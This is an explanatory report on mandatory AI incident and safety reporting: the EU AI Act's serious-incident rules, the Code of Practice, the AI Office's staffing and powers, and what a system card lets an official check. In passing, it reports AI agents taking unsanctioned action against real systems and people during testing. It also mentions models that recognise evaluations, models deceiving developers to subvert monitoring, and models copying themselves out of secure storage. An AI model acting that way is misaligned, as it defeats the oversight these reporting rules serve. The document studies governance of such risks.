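# Mandatory incident and safety reporting for AI developers: what it tells governments and where it falls short

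## Why governments require AI developers to report

Mandatory reporting rules require the companies that build the most capable AI models to give information about those models to a public authority, and sometimes to the public. Some rules require companies to report when a model has caused harm or got around its controls. Others require them to describe what a model can do and how they keep it safe. The European Union wrote both kinds of duty into its AI Act of 2024, California did so in a 2025 statute known as SB 53, and New York has followed with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. For general-purpose models, which can perform many unrelated tasks, the EU and California decide which developers to cover mainly by how much computing power went into training.

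These laws respond to the gap between what developers and governments know about AI models. A developer sees the training run, the test results, the logs of what customers do with a model, and how its own engineers use it before release, while a government sees the product and whatever the company chooses to publish, which has not been much. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested in September 2024, cites an index that scored fourteen major developers on their openness that year. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for the measures taken against them, and 15% for the effects of models once people use them. The index covers only public disclosure. Officials can sometimes learn more in private, but without a legal duty to report, the company decides what to tell them.

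The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments deciding whether to act. If officials act early on thin evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave no time to prepare. In 2025, experts looking at the same partial evidence on AI-enabled attacks and loss of control disagreed about whether such harm was months or decades away. Some of the evidence has since become more concrete. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers each published accounts of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during testing (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). Outsiders learned of these events because the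 organisations concerned wrote about them.

### Four sources of information

A government can learn what developers know in four main ways, which differ in who produces the information and who can check it.

| Source | Who produces it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report: a notice that something has gone wrong, with the facts, likely cause and measures taken | The developer, after the event | The authority, if it can obtain logs and other records |
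| Safety report: an account of a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards | The developer, usually around a release | The authority and, for a published report, outside researchers, as far as their access to the model allows |
| Request for information: a formal demand for documents or answers | The developer, in reply to questions the authority has chosen | The authority, by comparing the reply with earlier filings |
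| Government-run evaluation: a test of the model | A public body's staff, or others under their direction | The public body, which can repeat the test while it has access |

Developers call the safety reports they publish system cards. The safety report they send to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, is called a Model Report.

The developer supplies the facts in every row but the last. A request for information lets the authority pick the subject, which helps only if its staff know enough to ask the right question. Testing removes the need to rely on the developer's word, but it shows only how a model behaves under test, and Bommasani and colleagues point to evidence that models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. Testing also cannot show what happened inside a company's own systems last month. To learn that, an official needs an incident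 report or a well-chosen request for information.

### From an event to a decision

An incident report is useful to a government only if it changes a decision, such as whether to warn other developers, open an investigation or write a new rule. For that to happen, someone has to detect the incident, someone at the company has to judge that the law covers it, the company has to send the report, and officials have to understand it. If any of these steps fails, the authority is no better off than it would be without a reporting duty, and slightly worse off if it takes a lack of reports as evidence of safety.

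AI incidents can be hard to detect. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes how developers monitor their models. Fast automated classifiers screen inputs and outputs in real time, slower ones re-examine flagged exchanges, and developers periodically review logs for failures that the fast classifiers missed. The paper cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The figure is a rough guide, because production incidents at a cloud service differ from dangerous behaviour by a model, but it suggests that a company can monitor extensively and still hear about many failures from others. Other signs of failure reach cloud hosts or firms that have built products on the model, rather than the developer. Where a harm is spread thinly over many people, the developer may learn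 of it only if they complain.

Whether the company judges an event reportable depends on how the law defines a reportable event and how the company counts incidents. Sidhu and colleagues say it is still unsolved when an incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. This matters because a thousand small failures may each fall below a legal threshold that they would cross if counted together. According to Schwab and colleagues, Gomez and colleagues compared the EU's AI Act with SB 53 and found no mechanism for adding up related incidents.

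Even mandatory reporting systems suffer from low compliance, and Bommasani and colleagues cite the reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines as an example. They expect reporting to work better where the reporter shares the authority's interest in the problem or has some protection. One example is the confidential reporting system that NASA runs for the US aviation regulator. An AI developer's interests are more mixed. It may well want competitors to avoid the same accident, but it is unlikely to want an investigation or news coverage.

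The European Commission's reporting template includes the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves the definitive cause to a later report. That is sensible in the first days after an incident, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may yield uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows. To judge whether the likely cause is the real one, an authority needs a record of what the model did, which tools and permissions it had, and who at the company approved them. It also needs staff who can interpret that record. Without both, it can file the report and check that it came on time, but it cannot tell whether the report is complete.

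Changing a decision takes legal power as well as understanding. Of the eleven jurisdictions in the study by Schwab and colleagues that have a body for evaluating AI, only the EU's can act on what it finds. The study divides a legal reporting duty into four parts: an addressee, a trigger, a period and a consequence for failing to report. These parts cover how a company judges an event and sends a notice, so a statute can include all four even though the event goes undetected or nobody reads the notice.

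### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused reportable harm but did not. For example, a model under test might obtain a login to an electricity company's network, and an engineer might notice and cut the connection before anything fails. An investigator could still learn much of what a blackout would have shown about the model and how the developer was testing it. Mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses for this reason. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

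Definitions explain much of the gap. The EU's Act requires developers to report a "serious incident", defined by a list of harms that have already happened, including death and the serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies whose terminology many governments borrow, defines an AI incident in much the same way and uses a separate term, "hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to one. The stolen login is not an incident under either definition. SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident" also consists mostly of harms. The one exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York adopted the same definition, after an earlier version had required 100 deaths or serious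 injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The login would count in either state only if it involved deception of that kind. The AI Incident Database, a public archive with no legal force, is broader than any of these laws and accepts alleged "near harm".

Harm is a useful legal trigger for reporting because companies and governments can both usually see it. Deciding whether something was a near miss requires a judgement about what would have followed, and the company making that judgement is the one that would have to report. A wider trigger also means more paperwork for companies and governments. Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would nonetheless make companies report every incident and near miss, whatever its severity. Bommasani and colleagues would start with a tightly defined set of harms and widen it later, because over-inclusive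 criteria in other fields have sometimes produced so many reports that the important ones were hard to find. Starting narrow has a particular drawback for the most capable models. If the harms that most worry a government have not happened yet, a duty to report only actual harm may produce no reports for years, and then one that comes too late to prevent the harm it describes.

### The case for reporting, and two objections

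Bommasani and colleagues respond to the evidence dilemma by separating collecting evidence from deciding whether to impose restrictions. A government that cannot tell whether a risk is months or decades away can still require companies to hand over information that would help settle the question. If the risk turns out to be small, the requirement will have been less of a burden than a ban or a licensing scheme. They call such measures "evidence-generating" and include public disclosure, access for outside researchers, and incident reporting, which they call by its medical name, adverse event reporting.

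When risks are uncertain, incident reporting has an advantage over a safety standard because officials must specify which harms concern them but don't have to foresee the causes. A report can therefore reveal a type of failure that nobody had thought to regulate. Comparing reports from several companies can also expose a weakness that their models share. These benefits are reasoned expectations that nobody had yet measured for AI. They are based on other industries and on a US government committee's advice, which some of the same people helped write.

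The historical argument is stronger. Oil companies learned about climate risk from internal research and did not fully share what they knew with policymakers. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not attributing the same motives to AI companies, but the comparison holds as long as the party with the best evidence also has a financial interest in how others interpret it. Their incident-reporting proposal covers only models already in use, while the events that came to light in July 2026 happened during testing. They also observe that biosecurity rules govern internal research whether or not anyone releases a product. An AI reporting requirement would likewise have to cover internal testing to capture events like those in July 2026.

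Reporting can be kept fairly inexpensive for developers, despite the common complaint that it burdens them for little gain, at least where several jurisdictions don't each demand their own version of the same document. A company bears the cost of an incident report only when there is an incident, the authority can ask for less detail about minor events, and much of what a safety report contains already exists in the company's files. Companies can also give trade secrets to the government in confidence, provided the government can keep them secure. The government's own costs are harder to keep low. Bommasani and colleagues call reporting cheap to administer because the authority mostly waits for companies to write in. A page later they say that an effective system needs a continuing commitment of staff to assess the reports, and they cite an estimate in the billions of dollars over ten years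 for the US cybersecurity agency to administer and review mandatory cyber-incident reports. They think the benefits there probably far exceed the cost, but a legislature should not expect such benefits if it pays only to receive reports and not for the staff to assess them.

The opposite complaint is that reporting is too weak and takes the place of rules that would make models safer. Some scholars use the term "transparency washing" for cases where companies disclose information to officials and nothing changes. Bommasani and colleagues concede that transparency alone does not prevent or repair harm. They reply that published information also lets journalists, researchers and civil society apply pressure, and that a government can commit in advance to a plan for analysing and acting on what it receives. The argument about public pressure applies to a published system card but hardly to a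 confidential incident report, whose effect depends on the government's plan and therefore on the authority's staff and powers.

Schwab and colleagues offer some support for the complaint. They found no jurisdiction outside the EU that legally requires developers to have their models evaluated, and they conclude that the states which do engage with models build capacity to observe them rather than impose duties on developers. This doesn't show that observation displaced rules, since the same governments might otherwise have done nothing, and the EU imposes duties to assess and test alongside the duty to report.

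### How common the duties are

Half of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined have no duty to report serious AI incidents. The sample covers only jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, which excludes the United States and China. The study counts bills, guidance and strategies as well as law in force, and only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, so the other ten jurisdictions should not be assumed to have working reporting systems. Most of the incident-reporting provisions name a body to receive reports but leave the trigger, the deadline or both undefined. The count may also understate the duties developers face, because it would miss a duty that covered only near misses and it lists France and Germany separately from the EU, whose law binds developers there whatever national law contains.

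A second comparison, in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), uses a stricter test. A writing group from Chinese institutions graded 24 countries, including the United States and China, on public evidence up to 31 August 2026. Six had "relatively stable arrangements" for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. That grade requires an official channel, a legal duty, and a published record since 2024 of officials receiving or handling a specific AI incident. A country with a duty but no such record does not qualify, so the count of six does not show how many countries have a legal duty. The duty does not have to cover near misses, although the indicator's name mentions them. Sixteen of the 24 countries reached the same grade for monitoring AI risks in general. That requires an official body with that job, a published risk assessment, and either regular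 updates or public warnings, but it does not require a country to make developers report.

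## The European Union's reporting rules and the office that receives the reports

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest reporting duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, meaning the companies that develop the models and put them on the EU market. These providers report to the European Commission's AI Office in Brussels. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Act contains little detail. The deadlines, and most of what each document must contain, come from a voluntary code of practice that most of the leading European and American developers have signed.

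### Which models carry systemic risk

A provider first has to work out whether its model carries "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. In a Q&A on general-purpose models, the European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from other models with an equivalent impact, so the threshold rises as models improve.

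That definition is hard to apply to a model that nobody has tested yet, so the Act presumes that a model is a systemic-risk model if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider of such a model has to notify the Commission.

The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a July 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that the threshold had covered a handful of models when the Act passed but could cover hundreds within a few years. They suggested that the Commission update the threshold, consider criteria other than computing power, and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. The AI Office also has an interest in the threshold, because each model above it adds another set of documents to read.

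### Article 55 and the definition of a serious incident

Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to do four things: evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; protect the model and the hardware that holds it against theft and intrusion; and keep track of serious incidents. Only the last is itself a reporting duty. The provider must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*).

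Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

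The words "directly or indirectly" make the definition wide. If criminals use a model to write software that permanently shuts down a water company, the event qualifies even though the model contributed to the damage indirectly. The requirement that a disruption be irreversible narrows the definition. A cyberattack that blacks out a city for a day is serious, but a provider could reasonably argue that the disruption was not irreversible because engineers could restore the power.

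The definition also refers to an AI *system*, while Article 55 applies to providers of *models*. A model is a component of a system, which is the finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts insurance claims. Another company often runs the system in which the harm occurs, so the model's provider may learn of the harm only from a customer, a journalist or the police.

The Act does not define "without undue delay" as a number of days. A provider that has not signed the code has only that phrase as guidance, and the Commission would have to argue case by case about which delays were undue.

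### The Code of Practice and the Model Report

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the four duties into ten commitments. A provider can follow the chapter to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, but doing so is not conclusive evidence. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, X has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has signed none of it. Meta has the same Article 55 duties as any other provider of a systemic-risk model, but it has not committed to the Code's deadlines or lists of contents.

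A signatory's first document is a Safety and Security Framework, a company-wide policy on how it assesses risk, what level of risk it accepts and who is responsible. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of the company approving it. The framework must include the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached so far. This gives officials some warning of riskier models, if the estimate is honest and someone at the office compares it with other companies' estimates.

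The second document is the Model Report, which covers a particular model. Under the chapter, it must contain:

- a description of the model, how the company trained it, and how people use it, including any use in developing or overseeing other models
- the instructions and principles the model should follow, including its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything)
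- a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with an account of how the company ran and scored the tests and how hard it tried to bring out the model's full abilities
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks
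- the safeguards in place and their limitations
- any available reports from independent evaluators, or a justification for not using one
- a general account of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months
- anything that changes the wider risk picture, such as a new training method or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow

Some of these items are far more useful to an inspector than others. A company can write a persuasive general justification for almost any release, but it is harder to state in advance the conditions that would defeat that justification, because an official can later check whether they have occurred. The random samples let a specialist see whether a model scored low on a dangerous task because it couldn't do the task or because the test was badly designed, which is one of the main difficulties with safety reports.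 But the samples have to be read by a specialist, and five are very few when the main concern is a rare behaviour.

The Model Report is due by the time the provider places the model on the market. The AI Office does not have to approve the report first, so the model can go on sale the day the office receives it. A provider can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and the provider immediately supplies an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and any changes to the risks. The company decides whether the risks are acceptable, and the office reads its reasoning afterwards. Because the deadline depends on a market release, the Code sets no date for reporting on a model that a company only uses internally, and there is dispute over how far the Act's duties apply to models still in testing.

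Providers must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to think that their justification no longer holds. If a deliberate change to the model would undermine the justification, they must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, a provider sends the office an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it is about as safe as a model the provider has already assessed. The office receives these reports unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

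### The incident report, field by field

On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents with systemic-risk models. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) gives the stated purpose as consistent and transparent reporting. The template's fields follow the information that the Code's Commitment 9 requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). That commitment lists nine items:

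1. The start and end dates of the incident, or the best approximation.
2. The harm, and the victim or group affected.
3. The chain of events that led to the incident, directly or indirectly.
4. The model involved.
5. A description of the available material on the model's involvement. The provider describes the evidence here and does not have to attach it, so logs and transcripts stay with the company unless the office asks for them.
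6. What the provider has done or intends to do in response. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson whom Hennis quotes, said in September 2026 that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that providers must be precise about the measures they intend to take.
7. What, if anything, the provider recommends that the authorities do.
8. A root cause analysis. It covers the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguard that failed or that someone got around.
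9. Any connected patterns from monitoring the model after release, such as data on near misses.

The first seven items go into an initial report, and the provider adds the last two as it learns more. It supplies everything "to the best of their knowledge" and has to record which items it does not yet have.

Samwald and colleagues set the deadline for the initial report according to the type of harm.

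| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

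A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. The deadlines also apply when the provider only suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model contributed to the incident, and they allow for exceptional circumstances. Providers have more time to report a death than a cyberattack, presumably because an intrusion may still be spreading when it is reported.

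The period starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the incident. If an attack happens on 1 March and the provider learns on 20 March that the attackers used its model, a five-day deadline falls on 25 March. A provider that monitors its models poorly therefore gets more time. To offset this, the Code commits signatories to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell customers and other outsiders how they can report problems. Yet the date the provider became aware is not among the nine items. If the provider does not volunteer it, an official has to ask for it before deciding whether the report came on time.

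The row on cybersecurity breaches raises a harder problem, because Article 3(49) has no such category. Suppose someone steals the weights of a frontier model and nothing else happens. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting the theft, but the theft has not killed anyone, stopped a power station or obviously damaged property. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation, so on a strict reading the Code sets a deadline for an event that the Act may not require anyone to report. A cautious company would report the theft anyway, but one that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have a respectable legal argument for not reporting it, even though it is one of the events governments would most want to know about.

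After the initial report, the provider sends the office an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report covering all nine items within 60 days of resolving it. An incident counts as resolved once the provider has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The provider initially decides whether it has done this, so the office may wait months for the final root cause analysis if the investigation is slow, although the four-weekly updates should show whether it is making progress. A provider can cover several similar serious incidents in one report. This saves paperwork but does not help with small failures that matter only in aggregate, since each event in the report must already be a serious incident.

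Signatories keep their records for at least five years. The Code supports starting these records before anything goes wrong, because companies may lose or overwrite the relevant information before they learn of an incident.

### Near misses and the promise about blame

The Act does not mention near misses, but the Code does. Hennis counts three places where the Code requires providers to consider them: when they identify risks, when they reassess their framework, and when they decide whether to update a Model Report. Commitment 9 contains a fourth mention, in the last item of the incident report.

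None of these creates a duty to report a near miss when it happens. The AI Office might learn of one from a later update to a Model Report, if the provider concludes that the near miss undermined the case for the model's safety, or from a report about another incident that did cause harm. A provider can therefore keep a full internal record of near misses and send the office very little of it. The record would still be valuable to officials, who could request it later if they knew or guessed that it existed.

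To make companies less afraid of reporting, the Code states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to the EU's data-protection rules, under which notifying the authorities of a breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, and adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold. The statement appears in a recital, where signatories set out their shared understanding. It means that nobody should treat filing a report as a confession, but it does not promise that the Commission will disregard the facts in the report. A company whose root cause analysis reveals that it skipped a required test has still given the regulator evidence of a breach.

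The recital probably makes it less risky for a company to report a borderline event. It can help less when the event exposes a clear breach, which is when the company has the most to lose.

### Article 73 is a separate duty

Article 73 of the Act also contains a duty to report serious incidents. It is easy to confuse with the Article 55 duty for systemic-risk models because both use the definition in Article 3(49). Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, which the Act classifies by their use, such as selecting job applicants. Providers of these systems report to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). This draft template is a different document from the November 2025 template, and the draft guidance explicitly excludes the Article 55 duty.

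A 2026 amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products. Some references, including the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page, still give the original date of 2 August 2026. The amendment did not change when the duties on general-purpose models apply, so a frontier developer must already report serious incidents to the AI Office, while a company selling high-risk recruitment software has more than a year to prepare.

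### The powers behind the reports

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to act on a report it finds late, lacking in detail or alarming. It can request information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Article 91 lets the Commission require a provider to produce documents and any further information needed to show compliance, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, identify the information, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission sent its first requests in late August 2026. Officials can use these requests to obtain much of what the incident report leaves out. For example, they can demand the material when a company reports that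 "material is available" on a model's involvement, or ask when the company became aware of the incident if it gave no date.

The AI Office can also test the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the Board, a body of representatives from the member states. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* reproduces the text, which allows testing to check a provider's compliance when its answers under Article 91 were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU, in particular after the office's scientific panel has issued a formal alert. The second ground does not require an insufficient answer, so the office can test a model even if its provider has answered every request in full. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. Blue Note Logic's *Power to conduct evaluations* shows from the article's later paragraphs that the Commission can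 also demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission has adopted a regulation with more detailed procedures for evaluations and fines.

The office can then order measures ranging from better safeguards to limits on a model's availability. Mondaq's commentary describes restricting availability in the EU as a measure for serious cases. For a large developer, losing access to the EU market could cost more than any fine.

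The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider can receive a fine if it intentionally or negligently does any of four things:

- breaks the relevant rules of the Act
- ignores a request for information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
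- fails to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested
- refuses access to a model for an evaluation

The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response before deciding, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Sorena's *Penalties and fines* gives a ceiling of 3% of turnover for model providers. The ceiling of 7% or €35 million, which press coverage of the Act often cites as the maximum, applies to the practices that Article 5 prohibits, such as certain kinds of manipulation.

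The power to interview staff causes similar confusion. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations. According to Mondaq's commentary, the power to interview people and inspect premises covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that built the underlying model. The commentary describes no such power over models themselves. If an incident involves a model being tested and no product, the office may have to rely on written answers and its own evaluations.

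These powers let the Commission penalize dishonest reporting, but only when someone notices it. The Commission cannot fine a company for an incomplete answer without knowing what is missing. It also needs people who can design a test that the developer has not already run and explain the result to a court if it is to use Article 92 well.

### The people who read the reports

In July 2025 the chairs of the Code's safety chapter called for 100 staff in the AI Safety unit, the part of the office that deals with systemic-risk models, and 200 people in all to implement the Act. They praised the technical staff the office had already hired but thought there were too few. Because those staff were always working to urgent deadlines, the chairs wrote, it was "nobody's job" to follow developments in frontier AI and think about what they meant for the office. They wanted a separate unit to do this.

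A year later the office was well short of those numbers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people on 28 July 2026. Three days later, AP reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. In early August, *EU blir världens AI-polis*, on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, cited a Commission official who put the total staff at about 145 and an AI researcher who estimated that about 35 of them supervised the most capable models.

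It is unclear whether the official's 145 includes the 38, so the office's new total could be either 145 or about 183. Both are below the 200 that the chairs wanted. It is also unclear how many of the 38 will work on frontier models, because AP reports that the team's job also includes deepfakes, sexually explicit images and labels on AI-generated content. Even if all 38 joined the 36, that would make 74 people, fewer than the 100 that the chairs had recommended a year earlier for fewer and weaker models.

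The number of staff who could run or criticise a model evaluation is probably even smaller. The figure of 36 is the best available proxy for the technical staff, but a unit that supervises companies also needs lawyers, policy officers and managers, and no published breakdown separates them from the engineers.

A team of 36 can read all the documents the office is likely to receive, but would have much more difficulty checking them. With 5 to 15 providers, there are between about two and seven staff for each company. If ten providers each released two major models a year, the office would receive about 20 new Model Reports annually, plus updates, frameworks and incident reports. A single serious check, such as rerunning a cyberattack evaluation with better tools than the developer used, could occupy several specialists for weeks. The same people would also have to draft requests for information,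 assess the answers and respond to incidents, and two incidents at once could take up most of the unit. The staff can probably identify a weak report, but a developer with something to hide would send a well-written one, and it is much less certain that the staff could find the flaw in it.

Low funding and low pay explain part of the shortage. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) cites figures from the Center for Future Generations that put the office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million that the UK's AI Security Institute started with. At least two of the office's staff left for the institute that year. Dagens PS blames slow recruitment largely on the EU's rigid salary scales, which compete poorly with pay at AI companies. The chairs also urged the Commission to change its hiring rules, warning that many of the people it needed would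 otherwise go elsewhere.

### Outside experts and informants

The office gets help from outside its staff. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent AI experts that had held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began. The panel advises the office and the national authorities, and it can issue the alerts that lead to an evaluation under Article 92. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and verification of AI-enabled systems. The panel could be very useful for deciding which questions to ask, but it can't replace full-time staff, because its members advise from outside and can assess a particular incident only if the office gives them the evidence.

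Contracted evaluators could supplement the office's staff, because Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to test models on its behalf. The Commission named none when it announced the start of enforcement, and it may struggle to find them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even smaller than the office's own unit. Providers draw on the same pool, since the Code calls for them to use independent evaluators for many of their models. An expert who has recently worked for a developer is a poor choice to check that developer's report, so some qualified experts would be unsuitable.

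The whistleblower tool gives people who work with a provider a secure way to tell the AI Office about possible violations. The chairs had asked for a dedicated channel of this kind in 2025. An engineer who knows that an incident report leaves out an earlier warning can tell the office exactly which document to request, which could save a small team weeks of searching. The tool may also be the only way for officials to learn of an incident that a company decided not to report. The Code itself offers whistleblowers little protection. Signatories commit to promoting a healthy risk culture, but the Code lists not retaliating against staff who take well-founded concerns about systemic risk to the authorities only as one example of what indicates such a culture. Companies that build products on a model have their own channel for reporting its provider, and they may see failures that the provider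 has missed. Staff at the office will have to sort all of these messages and separate important technical allegations from workplace grievances.

### Whether it is enough

Critics mostly think the office has too few staff. Lawfare calls it significantly under-resourced for its mandate and cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Dagens PS reports that the job will probably require more than 150. These are judgements by people who want strong enforcement, and nobody has measured how many specialists it takes to supervise a frontier developer. But the estimates are several times the size of the present unit, so the unit would be too small even if they were much too high.

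The Commission has not publicly set its own staffing target in response to the criticism. A Commission official told Soares that the office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers while monitoring the market and concerns from national regulators and citizens. In its announcement, the Commission stressed that effective enforcement also depends on member states giving their national authorities adequate resources. Those resources matter for enforcing the Act as a whole but do little for the oversight of general-purpose models, because the AI Office alone supervises their providers.

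Dialogue helps a small regulator. If a company answers informal questions quickly, the office doesn't have to draft a formal request, and the company's engineers can explain a log file that would take an outsider days to understand. But dialogue also makes the office more dependent on the company it supervises. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission, urging it to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, and that regulators should concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models without waiting for a major incident.

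Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Dagens PS that the Commission should not spend all its supervisory resources on cybersecurity and loss of control, or choose which risks to examine based on headlines. Her view is compatible in principle with close scrutiny of a few companies, since the office could still cover every type of risk. In practice, evaluating a model's effects on fundamental rights requires different specialists from testing its hacking skills, and with about 36 people the office will have few of either.

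## What a model safety report lets its reader check

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 with a system card. The *System Card* (2026) opens with a summary that includes three conclusions about catastrophic risk. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not new ones. It finds that AI has not doubled the pace of its own research for any sustained period. It also rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as low. Each conclusion rests on test results, which someone else might be able to repeat, and on a judgement by Anthropic's staff about what the results mean, so an official reading the card has to distinguish the two.

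### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers synthesizing existing weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 and applies the same expanded biological safeguards as on two earlier models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. An official can largely trust this judgment, because if it is wrong, the model will refuse some requests unnecessarily, whereas a mistake about CB-2 would be dangerous.

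The evidence on CB-2 is mostly a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model across Anthropic's tests, and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. The official therefore needs the earlier card as well, and if Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5.1, it has probably misjudged Opus 5.5 too. Relying on such comparisons for each new model can also make a trend hard to see, since several modest improvements in a row could carry a model over a threshold even if none of them seemed large enough to do so.

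Anthropic judges that these weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts, but that holds only if a skilled team couldn't work around them. In July, the AI commentator thezvi raised this objection to similar reasoning in *Claude Opus 5*. Anthropic had attributed Opus 5's weaker biology results to its tendency to check its own work unproductively and to misjudge the scope of a task. He replied that no smart user would let a model idle for eight hours of an expensive 24-hour study without stepping in or trying again. The objection is stronger for CB-2, which is about well-resourced teams. Anthropic could answer it by having experts try to correct the model as it works, and an official could ask whether it has done so.

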